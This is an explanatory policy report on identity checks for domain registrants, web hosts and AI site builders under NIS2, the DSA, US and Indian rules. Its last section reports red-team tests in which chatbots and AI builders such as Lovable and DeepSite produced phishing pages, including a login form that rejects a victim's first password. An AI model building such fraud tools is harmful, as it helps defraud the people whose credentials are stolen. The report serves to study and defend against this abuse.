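DENIC's *Domain holder verification* lists the accepted forms of proof, including electronic identity, an identity check by video or at a post office, official documents, payment records, and simple confirmation by email or post. Each DENIC member chooses which methods to offer, so "verified" can mean a passport check at one provider and only an email confirmation at another.

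DENIC compares addresses with outside databases. In a September 2026 interview with Domain Brief, *Mit ersten Löschungen rechnen wir ab Anfang Oktober*, DENIC board member Thomas Keller said the system checks all the registration data, especially whether the address is plausible, complete and consistent. This should catch a street that doesn't exist, but it might miss a real address that belongs to somebody else.

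The system screens five to ten million transactions a month, affecting about a million domains. At the time of the interview, about 36,000 domains were in quarantine, or 0.2 percent of the roughly 18 million .de names. DENIC had not deleted any, and Keller expected the first deletions in early October. The published deadlines allowed deletions from early August, so the procedure seems to run more slowly in practice. The 36,000 figure doesn't show how many domains belonged to fraudsters and how many to honest people who had moved house or missed an email.

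DENIC's request for proof also gives phishers a new pretext. In August DENIC warned about fake verification emails in its name. Keller replied that criminals had long impersonated registries and would use any occasion that made an email believable. DENIC now tells registrants that it never asks for passwords or payment and that its deadlines are always 5 or 83 days, so a threat to delete a domain within 24 hours is fake.

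Lawyers could also dispute how much data DENIC may demand. The German law's list of required data, which follows the directive's list, doesn't include a postal address. DENIC says the list is only a minimum and that the law separately requires it to keep all registration data accurate. It adds that two registrants with the same name would be hard to tell apart without an address.

### How other countries differ

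Austria follows a similar model under a law that took effect on 1 October 2026. According to nic.at's *NIS2 and NISG2026*, the registry asks for proof only if it finds a discrepancy. An individual then has to send a copy of an identity document and proof of address, such as a utility bill. A company has to send an extract from the company register and proof of address. The registrar has 14 days to complete the check. If it misses that deadline, nic.at sets a final one of seven days. If that passes too, nic.at takes the domain offline, and the registrant has another 30 days to respond before nic.at ends the contract.

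The Austrian law also requires a phone number. According to Domain Brief's *NIS2 gilt jetzt auch für .at, nic.at meldet reibungslose Umstellung*, about 34,000 registrants still lacked one on 1 September. Austria asks for stronger documents than Germany, but a suspicious .at domain normally stays online for the first 21 days. A registrar can take it offline sooner if the details are grossly wrong.

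Before NIS2, Denmark's registry, Punktum dk, already required every Danish registrant to confirm their identity with the national electronic ID. Its *Implementation of NIS2* (2024) describes the model that the registry and a group of registrars drew up for the new law, due in July 2025. Registrars can check identities themselves or leave it to Punktum dk. Whoever does the check verifies the registrant's name, address, phone number and email address at registration, and again if the details change or look suspicious. Punktum dk's published minutes of the group's meetings show that registrars including One.com and Team.blue wanted to keep the practice of holding a domain offline if there was a high risk that its data was wrong.

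Portugal and Croatia each use a different method. IP Twins, a registrar for corporate customers, reports that the Portuguese registry requires a check of every new registrant's phone number and email address before registration. The Croatian registry asks IP Twins for a signed and stamped declaration that the registrant's details are true. The domain can start working before the declaration arrives, and failing to send it has had no clear consequence so far.

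| Ending | Whom the checks cover | What they have to show | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| .de | Registrants with doubtful data | Name, address and email address | Usually after the domain goes online, before it if the risk is high |
| .at | Registrants with discrepancies in their data | Identity and address | After the domain goes online |
| .dk | Every new registrant | Name, address, phone and email | At registration |
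| .pt | Every new registrant | Working phone and email | Before registration |
| .hr | Registrants served by IP Twins | A signed declaration | The domain may go online first |

Checks that cover every new registrant can still be weak. Portugal checks all of them but asks only for a working phone and mailbox, while Germany checks few people but can ask for much better evidence. Only Denmark combines wide coverage with identity verification. Its results, along with Belgium's, are some of the best evidence on whether such checks reduce abuse.

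Belgium's law stands out for its rules on access to data, which require an answer to emergency requests within 24 hours. Moynihan lists the cybersecurity authorities, police, courts, intelligence services, tax authorities and business ministry among the bodies that can make requests. The Czech Republic focused on penalties. Its 2024 draft law proposed a fine of 50 million koruna (about $2 million) for breaking the rules on registration data, which could be enough to make a small reseller stop selling domains.

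These procedures also need reliable sources to check against. In October 2026 CENTR asked the EU for free automated access to company registers, many of which charge for their data, according to Domain Brief's *CENTR verlangt freien Zugang zu Handelsregistern und Domain-Löschungen nur als letztes Mittel*. It also said that registrars based outside the EU cannot use the planned EU digital identity wallet to check customers. These registrars must therefore comply with the law without one of the cheapest ways to do so.

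### Transposition so far

EU member states had to transpose NIS2 by October 2024. Only Belgium, Croatia, Italy and Lithuania transposed Article 28 in time, and the Commission opened proceedings against the other 23 in November 2024. Some laws omitted parts of the article. For example, Moynihan found that the Finnish draft and the Croatian law had no equivalent of the paragraph on duplicate collection.

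Most, but not all, of the delay was over by late 2026. *NIS2* (2026), from the German business news site Mittelstand Cafe, reported in July that the Commission had sued four member states and that the Dutch law would take effect on 15 August. Keller, who also chairs CENTR's board, said in September that some registries had complied before NIS2 existed, others had recently changed their rules or were about to, and some were still waiting for a national law.

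### Registrars could choose the laxest state

National differences matter most when a registrar can choose which country's rules apply to it. The Dutch registry SIDN raised this problem soon after the directive's adoption in *Uniform implementation of NIS2 article 28 remains a long way off*. In its example, a Belgian registrar sells a .nl domain to a French person living in Spain, and it isn't obvious which of the four countries' rules apply. If Belgian rules applied and were stricter than Dutch ones, the Belgian registrar would have higher costs than its Dutch competitors. Customers would move to the cheaper registrars, and SIDN expected fraudsters, who care a lot about price, to follow. Registrars might then move too.

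Moynihan worries about governments as well. A state that wants to attract domain companies could accept a simple email check as verification.

Under Article 26 of the directive, a registrar is regulated by the state where it has its main establishment. SIDN proposed using the registry's location instead, so that anyone selling a .nl name would follow Dutch rules. Registries already achieve much of this through their own conditions. DENIC assesses every .de domain, whichever DENIC member sold it, so a registrar wouldn't exempt its customers by moving its headquarters.

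The gap is wider for .com, whose registry is American and leaves registrants' details with the registrar. A registrar in a lenient state could sell .com names across Europe after checking only an email address. Moving an existing European registrar to such a state would take some effort, because its main establishment is where it makes most of its cybersecurity decisions, and a letterbox office wouldn't count. A registrar outside the EU can choose a lenient state more easily, because it can place its representative in any member state where it offers services, and that state then supervises all its European business.

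SIDN and Moynihan wrote before most of the national laws took effect, so these are predictions, but plausible ones given how little registrars earn on each name.

### The Commission's proposed changes

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (20 January 2026) would amend NIS2 to reduce its burden on companies. NIS2 currently covers DNS service providers, which run the servers that translate domain names into network addresses, whatever their size. The proposal would generally limit this to providers of at least medium size, which broadly means 50 or more staff. EUbusiness reports that the Commission estimates its changes to NIS2 would make compliance easier for 28,700 companies, including 6,200 micro or small enterprises.

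The proposal doesn't amend Article 28 or the rule that firms selling domain registrations are covered regardless of size. Under the proposal, a three-person web agency that runs nameservers for its clients and resells domain names to them would no longer have to follow the directive's rules on security measures and incident reporting. It would still have to help keep registration data accurate and answer access requests within 72 hours.

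A change of wording in the Commission's proposal could weaken the rules for registrars outside the EU. NIS2 now requires these registrars to appoint a representative if they offer services in the EU. The proposal would impose this duty on any "essential or important entity", but NIS2 lists firms that provide domain registration separately from those two groups. Under a literal reading, a foreign company that only sells domain names would no longer need a representative. Many large registrars also run nameservers or cloud services, so they would probably remain covered. The Commission's explanatory memorandum doesn't discuss registrars, and the change may be an oversight. If the Parliament and the Council adopt the proposal, member states will have 12 months to transpose it.

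### India's court-ordered checks

The strictest recent demand for customer checks outside the EU came from the Delhi High Court. China had imposed documentary checks on .cn buyers as early as 2009, but India's rules grew out of lawsuits by brand owners. Dabur, a consumer goods company, and other firms complained that unknown people were registering domains that imitated their names and using them for fraud. The court decided the batch of cases on 24 December 2025, according to *HT Media Ltd versus Pooja Sharma & Ors* (2025), one of the judgments.

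Justice Prathiba Singh ordered every registrar that offers services in India to carry out *e-KYC*, electronic identity verification, on its registrants. According to CADE Project's *Delhi High Court orders strict e-KYC for domain name registrants*, registrars must do this at registration and repeat it periodically. Unlike the Cooperation Group's advice, the order doesn't limit identity checks to risky registrations, so it would cover Thornby & Daughter, which imitates no brand.

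SCC Online's *Domain Name fraud* reports that the court also barred registrars and registries from masking registrants' details by default, and allowed them to offer privacy only as a paid option when a customer explicitly asks for it. This part of the order could expose more honest registrants than fraudsters, because a fraudster would surely pay for privacy, while a private individual with a blog might not know the option exists.

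Under another direction, registrars have 72 hours to give registrants' details to the police or to anyone with a legitimate interest. The EU sets the same deadline, but Verdictum's *Delhi High Court Grants Dynamic+ Injunction To ‘Dabur’* reports that the Indian duty includes payment information, which is harder to invent than a name.

GoDaddy, the world's largest domain seller, has contested the court's demands. In a related case (Delhi High Court, 2025), it said that it lacked the technology to keep infringing domains suspended continuously, and that locking a name after its paid registration period had ended would put the cost on registrars. The court repeated the Dabur directions in its order.

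GoDaddy has also appealed against the Dabur judgment, and the appeal came before the court in March, according to the order by Hari Shankar (2026) in *Godaddy Com Llc vs Dabur India Limited And Ors*. *GoDaddy warns India's fake-site crackdown could backfire* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's argument that ending default privacy could expose millions of legitimate owners. GoDaddy also called the directions "commercially destabilising" and said they could make companies reconsider operating in India, according to Deccan Chronicle's *GoDaddy* (2026). The company has an obvious interest in avoiding the expense, but if large registrars did leave, Indian customers could buy names from foreign firms that the court would find harder to reach. The appeal was still pending in early July 2026, when Gulf Times' *World's top domain seller GoDaddy challenges India's web crackdown* (2026) reported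 on it.

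## Customer checks by hosting providers

Most of the rules that make registrars check their customers do not apply to the companies that host websites. NIS2 requires larger cloud and data-centre companies to secure their systems and report incidents, but its duty to verify customers covers only domain registrations. Hosts also have no equivalent of ICANN, whose contracts bind every registrar for generic top-level domains. CleanDNS handles abuse reports for registries, registrars and hosts. Its chief legal officer argued in *Agentic AI and DNS liability with Alan Woods (CleanDNS)* (Catania, 2026) that campaigners concentrate on domain names because somebody can enforce rules there, even where a host would be better placed to act.

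### What a host can see

At sign-up, a host usually knows little more about a customer than a registrar does. When the US Department of Commerce asked about current practice in 2021, respondents said hosts collected no uniform set of customer data beyond an email address and a means of payment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

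The host learns much more once the site is running. How much depends on the service.

| Service | What the customer gets | What the provider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Shared hosting | Space on a server that the provider runs | All the files, visitors and logins |
| Virtual server | A slice of a machine, which the customer runs | Traffic and account logins, and the files if it opens the customer's disk |
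| Dedicated server | A whole machine | Traffic and account logins, but perhaps not the files if the customer has encrypted them |
| Content-delivery network (CDN) | Copies of the site on machines around the world | The pages, the visitors and the address of the server behind them |

A registrar can visit a phishing page like anyone else, but a shared host can also read the script that sends the stolen passwords to the thief. Phishers often reuse such scripts, so the host can search its other accounts for the same file and remove copies that nobody has reported. The files of a fake shop like Thornby & Daughter would look like any small shop's, but the host might still notice the same forty product pictures in thirty accounts, or one person logging in to all of them.

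A host can also repair a hacked site with less damage than a registrar can. On the bakery's site, the host could delete the folder with the fake bank login and leave the rest online, while a registrar could only suspend the whole domain, which would also cut off the bakery's email. EU law bars governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything they store, but hosts may look for abuse voluntarily.

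### How the operator stays hidden

Many hosts sell to resellers, who rent a large server, divide it and sell the parts under their own brand. The host then knows the reseller but may not know the reseller's customers, such as Thornby & Daughter. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which wrote the proposal discussed below, complained that foreign resellers might not record customers' identities, which would leave investigators with nobody who can answer a court order.

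Hosts also learn less about customers who prepay. A host that bills monthly in arrears wants to know who owes it money, but a customer who pays for three months in advance, perhaps in cryptocurrency, owes nothing. A fraudster can also log in through a virtual private network (VPN), which relays traffic so that the host sees the VPN's address instead of the customer's.

A CDN, like a reverse proxy, hides the host from the public. If a defrauded customer looks up the server behind Thornby & Daughter, they will find the CDN. The CDN may forward their complaint to the host, which forwards it to the reseller, which forwards it to an email address the fraudster no longer reads. The complaint then goes unread even though each firm has passed it on correctly. An identity check by the host would not have helped, because the host's customer was the reseller. A duty to check customers would therefore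 have to cover every reseller in the chain, as well as the CDN.

### The EU's rule for marketplaces

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online intermediaries, contains a customer check, but it applies to online marketplaces and not to ordinary hosts. Article 30, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, covers platforms on which consumers can buy from traders. Before a trader can offer goods to consumers in the EU, the platform must obtain:

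- the trader's name, address, phone number and email address
- a copy of an identity document, or an electronic identification
- payment account details
- the company-register entry, if there is one
- a signed promise to offer only goods and services that comply with EU law.

The platform must then make "best efforts" to assess whether this information is reliable and complete, using free official databases or documents from the trader. It doesn't have to check that the trader's face matches the passport, so a fraudster could submit a copy of someone else's. If the platform later has reason to think the details are wrong, it must ask for a correction and suspend a trader who doesn't provide one. Traders can complain if the platform refuses or suspends them, but registrants cannot yet do so under ICANN's draft policy.

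Buyers can see the trader's name, contact details and register number, but not the identity document, which the platform must delete six months after its contract with the trader ends. If the marketplace closed Thornby & Daughter's account in January, it would have to delete the passport copy by the end of July, possibly before the police asked for it.

Small marketplaces are exempt. *Obligations of online marketplace providers*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, uses the EU's standard definition of micro and small enterprises, which broadly means fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. The exemption ends if a platform reaches 45 million users in the EU.

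The article would apply to Thornby & Daughter only if the fraudster sold through a larger marketplace. The law firm Freshfields explains that a shop selling only its own goods isn't a marketplace, because no outside trader is involved. The DSA's recitals also exclude web hosting that only provides the infrastructure for somebody else's site. A fraudster who would have to show a passport to sell nonexistent jumpers on a marketplace can therefore sell them from a rented server without showing one. The DSA does require hosts to accept and process reports of illegal content.

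### The campaign to include every host

Film companies and other rights holders wanted the DSA to go further. IFTA's *Know Your Business Customer* (2020), a presentation by a trade association for independent film companies, describes three "cyberlockers", sites that stored pirated films, which all used the same large French host. A court ordered the host to identify the people behind them, and the host's records showed that it had received more than €19 million for the three services. The listed customer for the biggest, Openload, was a Hong Kong company that had ceased to exist in 2016. The bills for two of the services were paid from a Costa Rican advertising company's PayPal account or with untraceable credit cards. The host said that its customers' data were "purely declarative" and that it had no way to verify them.

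Other hosts had accepted worse. A Dutch host's customer lived at "Nergenslaan 11", or 11 Nowhere Lane.

IFTA asked the EU to make every intermediary that sells services to online businesses verify those businesses and drop any whose identity proved false. EU law has required online businesses to publish their name and address since 2000, but IFTA argued that the rule was useless as long as suppliers accepted false names. The Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires only online marketplaces to make these checks.

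The Openload case is strong evidence that hosts did not ask who their customers were, even when a cheap register lookup would have exposed a customer paying them millions. It is weaker evidence about fake shops. A check can hinder a piracy site because the site needs a great deal of storage for years, while a seasonal shop needs only a few euros' worth of hosting for three months. The proposal also depends on knowing which customers are businesses, since a fraudster could open the account as a private person unless hosts checked private customers too.

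The Digital Citizens Alliance, an American campaign group, made a similar case in *Peddling For Profit* (2022). Investigators for the report registered untraceablegunsforsale.com through GoDaddy, whose web builder helped them create a possible site design within minutes. In a YouGov survey of 1,000 American adults included in the report, 82 percent supported making technology companies verify their business customers. The published results don't show whether people would still support this if they had to upload a passport themselves or pay more for a website.

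### Russmedia: checking advertisers before publication

In December 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled that a different law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), creates a duty to identify some users. According to *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), an unidentified person posted an advertisement in August 2018 on publi24.ro, a Romanian marketplace owned by Russmedia, falsely stating that a woman was offering sexual services. It included her photographs and phone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000, an appeal court overturned the award on the grounds that Russmedia was merely a host, and a higher court asked the Court of Justice for guidance.

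The judges found that Russmedia was a *controller* of the personal data in the advertisement, meaning that it helped decide why and how to publish the data. They also found that information about a person's sex life is sensitive data even when it is false, and the GDPR protects such data especially strictly. Finally, they held that a controller cannot avoid its GDPR duties by relying on the rule that protects hosts from liability for content they don't know about.

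A marketplace in Russmedia's position must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them and verify whether the advertiser is the person described. If the advertiser is someone else, the marketplace must refuse the advertisement unless the advertiser can show that the person explicitly consented or that another GDPR exception applies. It must also take measures to prevent other sites from copying such advertisements. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-492/23* (2025) quotes the court as treating anonymous posting as among the factors that make an infringement very likely.

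Lawyers disagree about how many other services the judgment covers. The court relied partly on Russmedia's terms of use, which let it copy, modify and pass on users' content, and on its influence over how the advertisements appeared. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) struggled to think of a platform for user-generated content that wouldn't count as a controller on this reasoning. Lorna Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, agrees that many services have similar terms, but stresses that the duties in this case depended on sensitive data. Cisse and O'Connell (2026), in *Does Russmedia mean indeterminate liability for online platforms*, think the judgment may be limited to the facts of the case, but find little in the reasoning that would confine it to advertisements.

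An ordinary web host has a better defence. Vischer's *ECJ Russmedia ruling* (2025), an analysis by a Swiss law firm, points out that such a host mainly supplies storage and has much less influence over publication than a marketplace or social network. A host that processes data only on its customer's instructions is a *processor*, which has lighter duties. On this view, a host could weaken its position by reserving broad rights to reuse customers' content for its own purposes.

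Even a broad reading of the judgment would do little about synthetic fronts. An advertisement for jumpers contains no sensitive data, so the marketplace wouldn't have to verify Thornby & Daughter. The judgment would more likely apply to a fake clinic that used a real patient's photograph and diagnosis, but the check would establish whether the advertiser was the patient or had the patient's consent, not whether the clinic existed. Woods notes that the court also left open what proof of identity is enough. A marketplace that asks for too much would end anonymous posting for people with good reasons to want it.

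### The American proposal for cloud providers

The United States came closer than the EU to making hosts identify their customers. The aim was to catch foreign hackers who rented American servers for espionage and theft and moved to new ones before investigators could follow. An executive order of January 2021 required the Commerce Department to propose identity checks, and the department published its proposal on 29 January 2024.

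The Commerce Department's proposal covered "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented computing power or storage on which customers run their own software. According to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, this included virtual and dedicated servers. Commerce also read the term to include proxy services and content delivery networks, but not domain registration. American providers and their resellers, at home and abroad, would have had to run a programme to identify foreign customers. They would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, and keep the records for two years after an account closed.

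Commerce could also have barred or restricted accounts from a particular country, or for a particular foreign person, after finding a pattern of malicious use. Another provision, based on an October 2023 executive order on AI, would have required providers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models capable of assisting cyberattacks.

The proposal would have required providers to verify only foreign customers, which would have given fraudsters a reason to pose as Americans. It therefore depended on providers being able to tell foreign customers from Americans at sign-up, when a provider might have only a name, a card number and an IP address masked by a VPN.

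#### The objections

i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) put the case for hosts, registries and registrars, most of them small or medium-sized. The i2Coalition complained that the scope was too broad, that Commerce had miscalculated the cost and that there was no evidence the checks would work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called customer checks costly, especially for small firms, and ineffective against abuse on a large scale, and wanted the government to revise or withdraw the 2021 order. USCBC, which represents American companies that do business in China, argued that malicious customers could easily supply valid identification. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, published a joint letter arguing that cloud providers don't readily have much of the information they would have to report, such as how a customer trains its AI models.

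The hardest objection to answer is that criminals can present valid identification, because fraudsters can easily hire stand-ins and set up companies. But the Commerce Department also wanted records that would help investigators link accounts, and even a false identity can do that if it is reused. The lack of evidence that such checks work is a weaker objection, because hardly any country had tried them on hosts.

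The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) objected on privacy grounds to having providers collect information about their users and disclose it to the government.

Under the proposal, a provider could apply for an exemption from the identity checks by showing that it followed good practice in preventing, detecting and stopping abuse. Some critics preferred this alternative. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024) described it as promising, but asked Commerce to specify the minimum contents of such a programme and to give providers a fair hearing before revoking an exemption. Card networks similarly judge acquirers partly by how they deal with bad merchants. The exemption route also uses what a host sees after sign-up, which is not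 covered by an identity check.

#### Where it stands

Commerce has not adopted the proposal. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on AI in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. The 2021 order depends on a national emergency over cyberattacks, which the president extended again in March 2026 (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, 2026). Commerce could still finish the identity rule, but there is little sign that it plans to. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary of the department's trade-related plans, doesn't mention it.

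Commerce has instead imposed checks on a much smaller group of customers. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, companies need a licence to supply advanced AI chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres must examine their customers' direct and indirect owners, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that Commerce had held since 2009 that renting out computing power wasn't an export.

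This ownership check is demanding, but it applies only at or above a level of computing power equal to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and a fake shop needs none of those chips. Comments on the rule are open until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### India's order to server and VPN providers

India imposed a general duty on hosts more than three years before the Delhi High Court addressed registrars' duties. In April 2022 CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency, ordered data centres and providers of virtual servers, cloud services and VPNs to record their customers' validated names, addresses and phone numbers. They must also record the network addresses each customer receives, the customer's reason for hiring the service and, for companies, who owns them. They must keep these records for at least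 five years after the customer leaves. CERT-In exempted VPNs that companies run for their own staff, and postponed the duty to validate customers' details until 25 September 2022.

In response, ExpressVPN removed its servers from India in June 2022, and Surfshark, NordVPN and Proton VPN followed. Some of the companies said they had designed their systems not to hold the records that CERT-In wanted. ExpressVPN kept offering Indian network addresses from machines in Singapore and the UK, so its customers could still appear to be in India. The minister responsible, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said that companies unwilling to follow the rules were free to leave. SnTHostings, a small Indian provider of servers and VPNs, challenged the order in the Delhi High Court.

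Ordinary hosts had less reason to leave. A VPN company can serve Indians from Singapore with little loss of quality, but a bank or a shop may need its server close to its customers. Amazon's cloud business opened a second group of Indian data centres two months after the postponed deadline, though it had planned them long before. The episode shows that a provider will move if identity checks destroy what it sells and moving is easy, but not that most hosts would.

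### Hosts that check voluntarily

Hosts have commercial reasons to check new customers even where no law requires it. People who pay with stolen cards cause chargebacks, and a customer who sends spam can get the host's network addresses blocklisted, which may prevent other customers' email from being delivered.

According to webhosting.today (2026), a trade news site, the large German host Hetzner has brought in the identity-checking company iDenfy to verify new customers. Its head of marketing described the check as a matter of trust from the moment a customer signs up. The article presents the check as part of the industry's response to NIS2, although the directive does not require it of a company that only provides hosting.

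In March 2026 the same site found that GoDaddy, Hostinger and Namecheap had made no product changes because of NIS2. They may well screen customers in other ways, for example by looking for suspicious payments. But a fraudster whom Hetzner asks for a passport can try plenty of other hosts, so Hetzner's check will protect Hetzner more reliably than it protects shoppers. The risk of losing honest customers to competitors that ask for less also discourages hosts from checking everyone.

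### Hosts that serve criminals

Some hosts attract customers by not checking who they are. Police and security researchers call these *bulletproof* hosts because they ignore complaints and help customers stay online. A law requiring them to check passports would achieve little because they would ignore it. Governments have used sanctions against them instead.

In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host that had supplied servers to the LockBit ransomware group. In May the EU sanctioned Stark Industries, a host linked to Russian cyberattacks and disinformation, and in July the United States sanctioned the Russian host Aeza. In November the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Media Land, another Russian host used by ransomware groups.

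These firms used shell companies much as a fake shop would. Stark was registered in Britain, and so was a front for Zservers, a limited partnership, which is a type of business that Companies House's identity checks don't yet cover. After the American sanctions, Aeza moved some of its network to another British company, Hypercore, which the United States and Britain sanctioned in November. Sanctions name particular companies and people, so governments have to sanction each new company separately, and Aeza's new company took only a few months to start operating.

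Bulletproof hosts rent servers, network addresses and connections from ordinary companies, and sometimes resell space in a respectable data centre. Guidance that American cybersecurity agencies and their foreign partners published in November 2025 therefore advised internet providers to obtain verified identity information from prospective customers. The guidance isn't binding, but it applies the check where it could have the most effect, because one wholesale customer may serve thousands of criminal sites. A data centre that leases 200 servers to a newly formed company could afford to spend an hour finding out who owns it, but a host selling a €3 account could not.

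## Customer checks by AI site builders and model providers

An AI site builder that hosts its customers' sites sees as much as any shared host, and it also has the request that produced each site. No other firm between the fraudster and the victim has both, so builders are an obvious place for a customer check. Most builders currently ask customers for very little information.

### From prompt to published site

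Researchers have documented abuse of Lovable, a Swedish company's site builder, more than abuse of any other. Proofpoint's *Cybercriminals Abuse AI Website Creation App For Phishing* describes how the builder worked in 2025. The free plan allowed five prompts a day, but one long prompt could produce a whole site, which Lovable hosted free at an address ending in lovable.app. Free sites carried an "Edit with Lovable" badge, and any user could copy and alter them. Paying customers could remove the badge, make a project private and attach their own domain name, while Lovable still hosted the site.

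Thornby & Daughter would also have to connect its site to a payment firm. The fake UPS page on Lovable did not need one, because it sent victims' card details straight to a channel on the messaging app Telegram.

A builder could ask who the customer is at any of five points.

| Step | What the builder can learn | Check it could make | What the check would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing up | An email address, sometimes a phone number | Operational or identity verification | Anyone using a stand-in or stolen identity |
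| Generating | The written request | Refusing suspicious requests, or identifying whoever makes them | Harmless-looking requests, such as one for a knitwear shop |
| Publishing | The finished pages | Scanning the pages, identifying the publisher | Pages made here and published elsewhere |
| Attaching a domain | The domain name and usually a payment card | Card match, company-register lookup | Anyone who stays on a free address |
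| Collecting passwords or money | A login form or a payment connection | Proof of identity or of the company | Pages that only send visitors on to another site |

Builders mostly check at sign-up. Netcraft's *How the Rise of AI ‘Vibe Coding’ Introduced a New Phishing Shortcut* looked at a handful of platforms, some of which asked only for an email address. Several blocked well-known disposable mailboxes, but most accepted free ones from Gmail or Proton Mail. Luke Wood, who manages Netcraft's infrastructure partnerships, said fraudsters can open more accounts when the free allowance runs out, or pay with prepaid cards.

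Wood's comparison with older methods is a good argument for AI site builders to ask customers for more information. Phishers without technical skill used to rent ready-made kits by the month, and police could trace the payments, but a free builder account leaves no payment trail.

### Counting AI-built fraud

Proofpoint, which filters companies' email, has detected tens of thousands of malicious Lovable web addresses a month since February 2025. One campaign that month sent hundreds of thousands of messages and affected more than 5,000 organisations. Its Lovable page only asked visitors to solve a simple sum to screen out bots, then sent them to a fake Microsoft login page that ran on a rented phishing kit.

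In 2025, Trend Micro found fake robot tests of this kind on 52 Vercel sites, 43 Lovable sites and 3 Netlify sites. Vercel and Netlify also host ordinary developers' work, so people may have written some of these pages by hand. *Okta observes v0 AI tool used to build phishing sites* (Bordjiba and De la Hoz, 2025) gives more direct evidence of AI use. Bordjiba and De la Hoz, who work for the login company Okta, saw attackers use v0, Vercel's AI builder, to copy the sign-in pages of several brands, including one of Okta's customers. They reproduced the method but gave no count of such sites.

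The largest totals come from consumer security firms. Norton investigated 40 builders and blocked about 140,000 malicious AI-generated sites between January and August 2025, or roughly 580 a day. Nearly half were ordinary phishing pages, and about a quarter concerned cryptocurrency. Its examples include addresses on Webflow and Squarespace, where customers can also build pages by hand, and Norton doesn't explain how it identified the AI-generated ones. McCarty Carino reported that Netcraft identified 100,000 AI-generated sites imitating almost 200 brands in 2025. Netcraft's analysts looked for traces of AI in the code, such as leftover to-do lists and unusual numbers of emojis. Careful fraudsters could delete these traces, and legitimate AI-built sites might contain them too.

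Abuse has grown since. Wood said monthly reports to one platform rose from fewer than 250 in January 2025 to more than 4,000 by October. On another, attacks using AI tools rose from about 10 a month to more than 1,500 in March 2026. In June, Davison's *Corporate phishing technique uses popular AI web development platform* (2026) reported that the security firm Kaspersky had found attackers using EdgeOne Pages, a site-building and hosting service from the Chinese company Tencent, to target corporate email users. Kaspersky had earlier described similar attacks through the app builder Bubble.

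In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Hackers used Hugging Face’s AI site builder to create fake Microsoft login* that the security firm Aikido had found 42 phishing pages imitating 28 brands on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and small web apps. Of these, 29 were made with DeepSite, the platform's own AI builder.

Proofpoint sees only the links in its clients' email, and one site can have many links. Norton sees only the sites its users try to open. Neither firm can see how many legitimate sites a builder hosts, so part of the growth in abuse may reflect the growth of the builders. Both firms also sell protection against the threat they are counting. The most important gap for customer checks is that outsiders usually can't see the accounts behind the sites. A thousand phishing pages could come from one customer or a thousand, and an identity check would have very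 different effects in the two cases.

Hugging Face is unusual because anyone can see which account published a page. *Reputation Radar #22* (2026), a bulletin from the security-data company Reput.io, describes research by the software-security firm JFrog into pages that offered game cheats and led to password-stealing malware. JFrog found 3,501 of these pages on about 175 Hugging Face accounts, an average of 20 each. The pages linked to 1,559 GitHub code repositories, and the operators had opened a new GitHub account for almost every repository.

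AI builders' free addresses still account for only a minority of phishing. *US financial sector hit by 40,000 phishing URLs in H1 2026* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that about one in eight phishing addresses aimed at American financial firms used free hosting of any kind. Some of the rest may have been AI-built pages on the phishers' own domains.

### Filters, scans and takedowns

Builders can refuse a suspicious request before any page exists. Guardio Labs' *VibeScamming* (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude and Lovable with the prompts a novice scammer might use, from the first idea to a working phishing campaign. The AI Incident Database records resistance scores of 8 out of 10 for ChatGPT, 4.3 for Claude and 1.8 for Lovable, where higher is more resistant. Lovable built a copy of Microsoft's login page and added a control panel that listed victims' passwords. The test is from April 2025, and all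 three products have changed a good deal since.

Later tests also got past the filters. Netcraft's staff easily made working imitations of a postal service and a streaming service, which they never published. Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* tested six chatbots on scam emails. Most refused when the request made clear that the aim was to defraud older people, but Reuters judged the chatbots' safety training often ineffective. Grok wrote an email and included a warning that nobody should use it in the real world.

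The requests to DeepSite were much more incriminating than a request for a knitwear shop. *Reputation Radar #22* reports that the attackers asked it to hide their pages from search engines and, in some cases, to reject the first password a visitor entered so that the victim would type it twice. Honest shops don't need a login form that rejects correct passwords, so DeepSite had good evidence of fraud before it built the pages.

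Lovable says that in July 2025 it began checking prompts as customers typed them and scanning published projects every day. When Proofpoint sent it a list of malicious sites, Lovable matched some to a group its own staff had found and took down a cluster with hundreds of domains within the week. It later added a scanner made by Guardio, the security company that had given Lovable the lowest score in its test. Guardio says the scanner checks every site created on Lovable, and CTech's *Vibe coding unicorn Lovable and Israel's Guardio partner to tackle AI-generated web* describes the aim as catching abuse as soon as a site is generated. Because Guardio is now Lovable's partner, somebody else should measure whether the scanner works.

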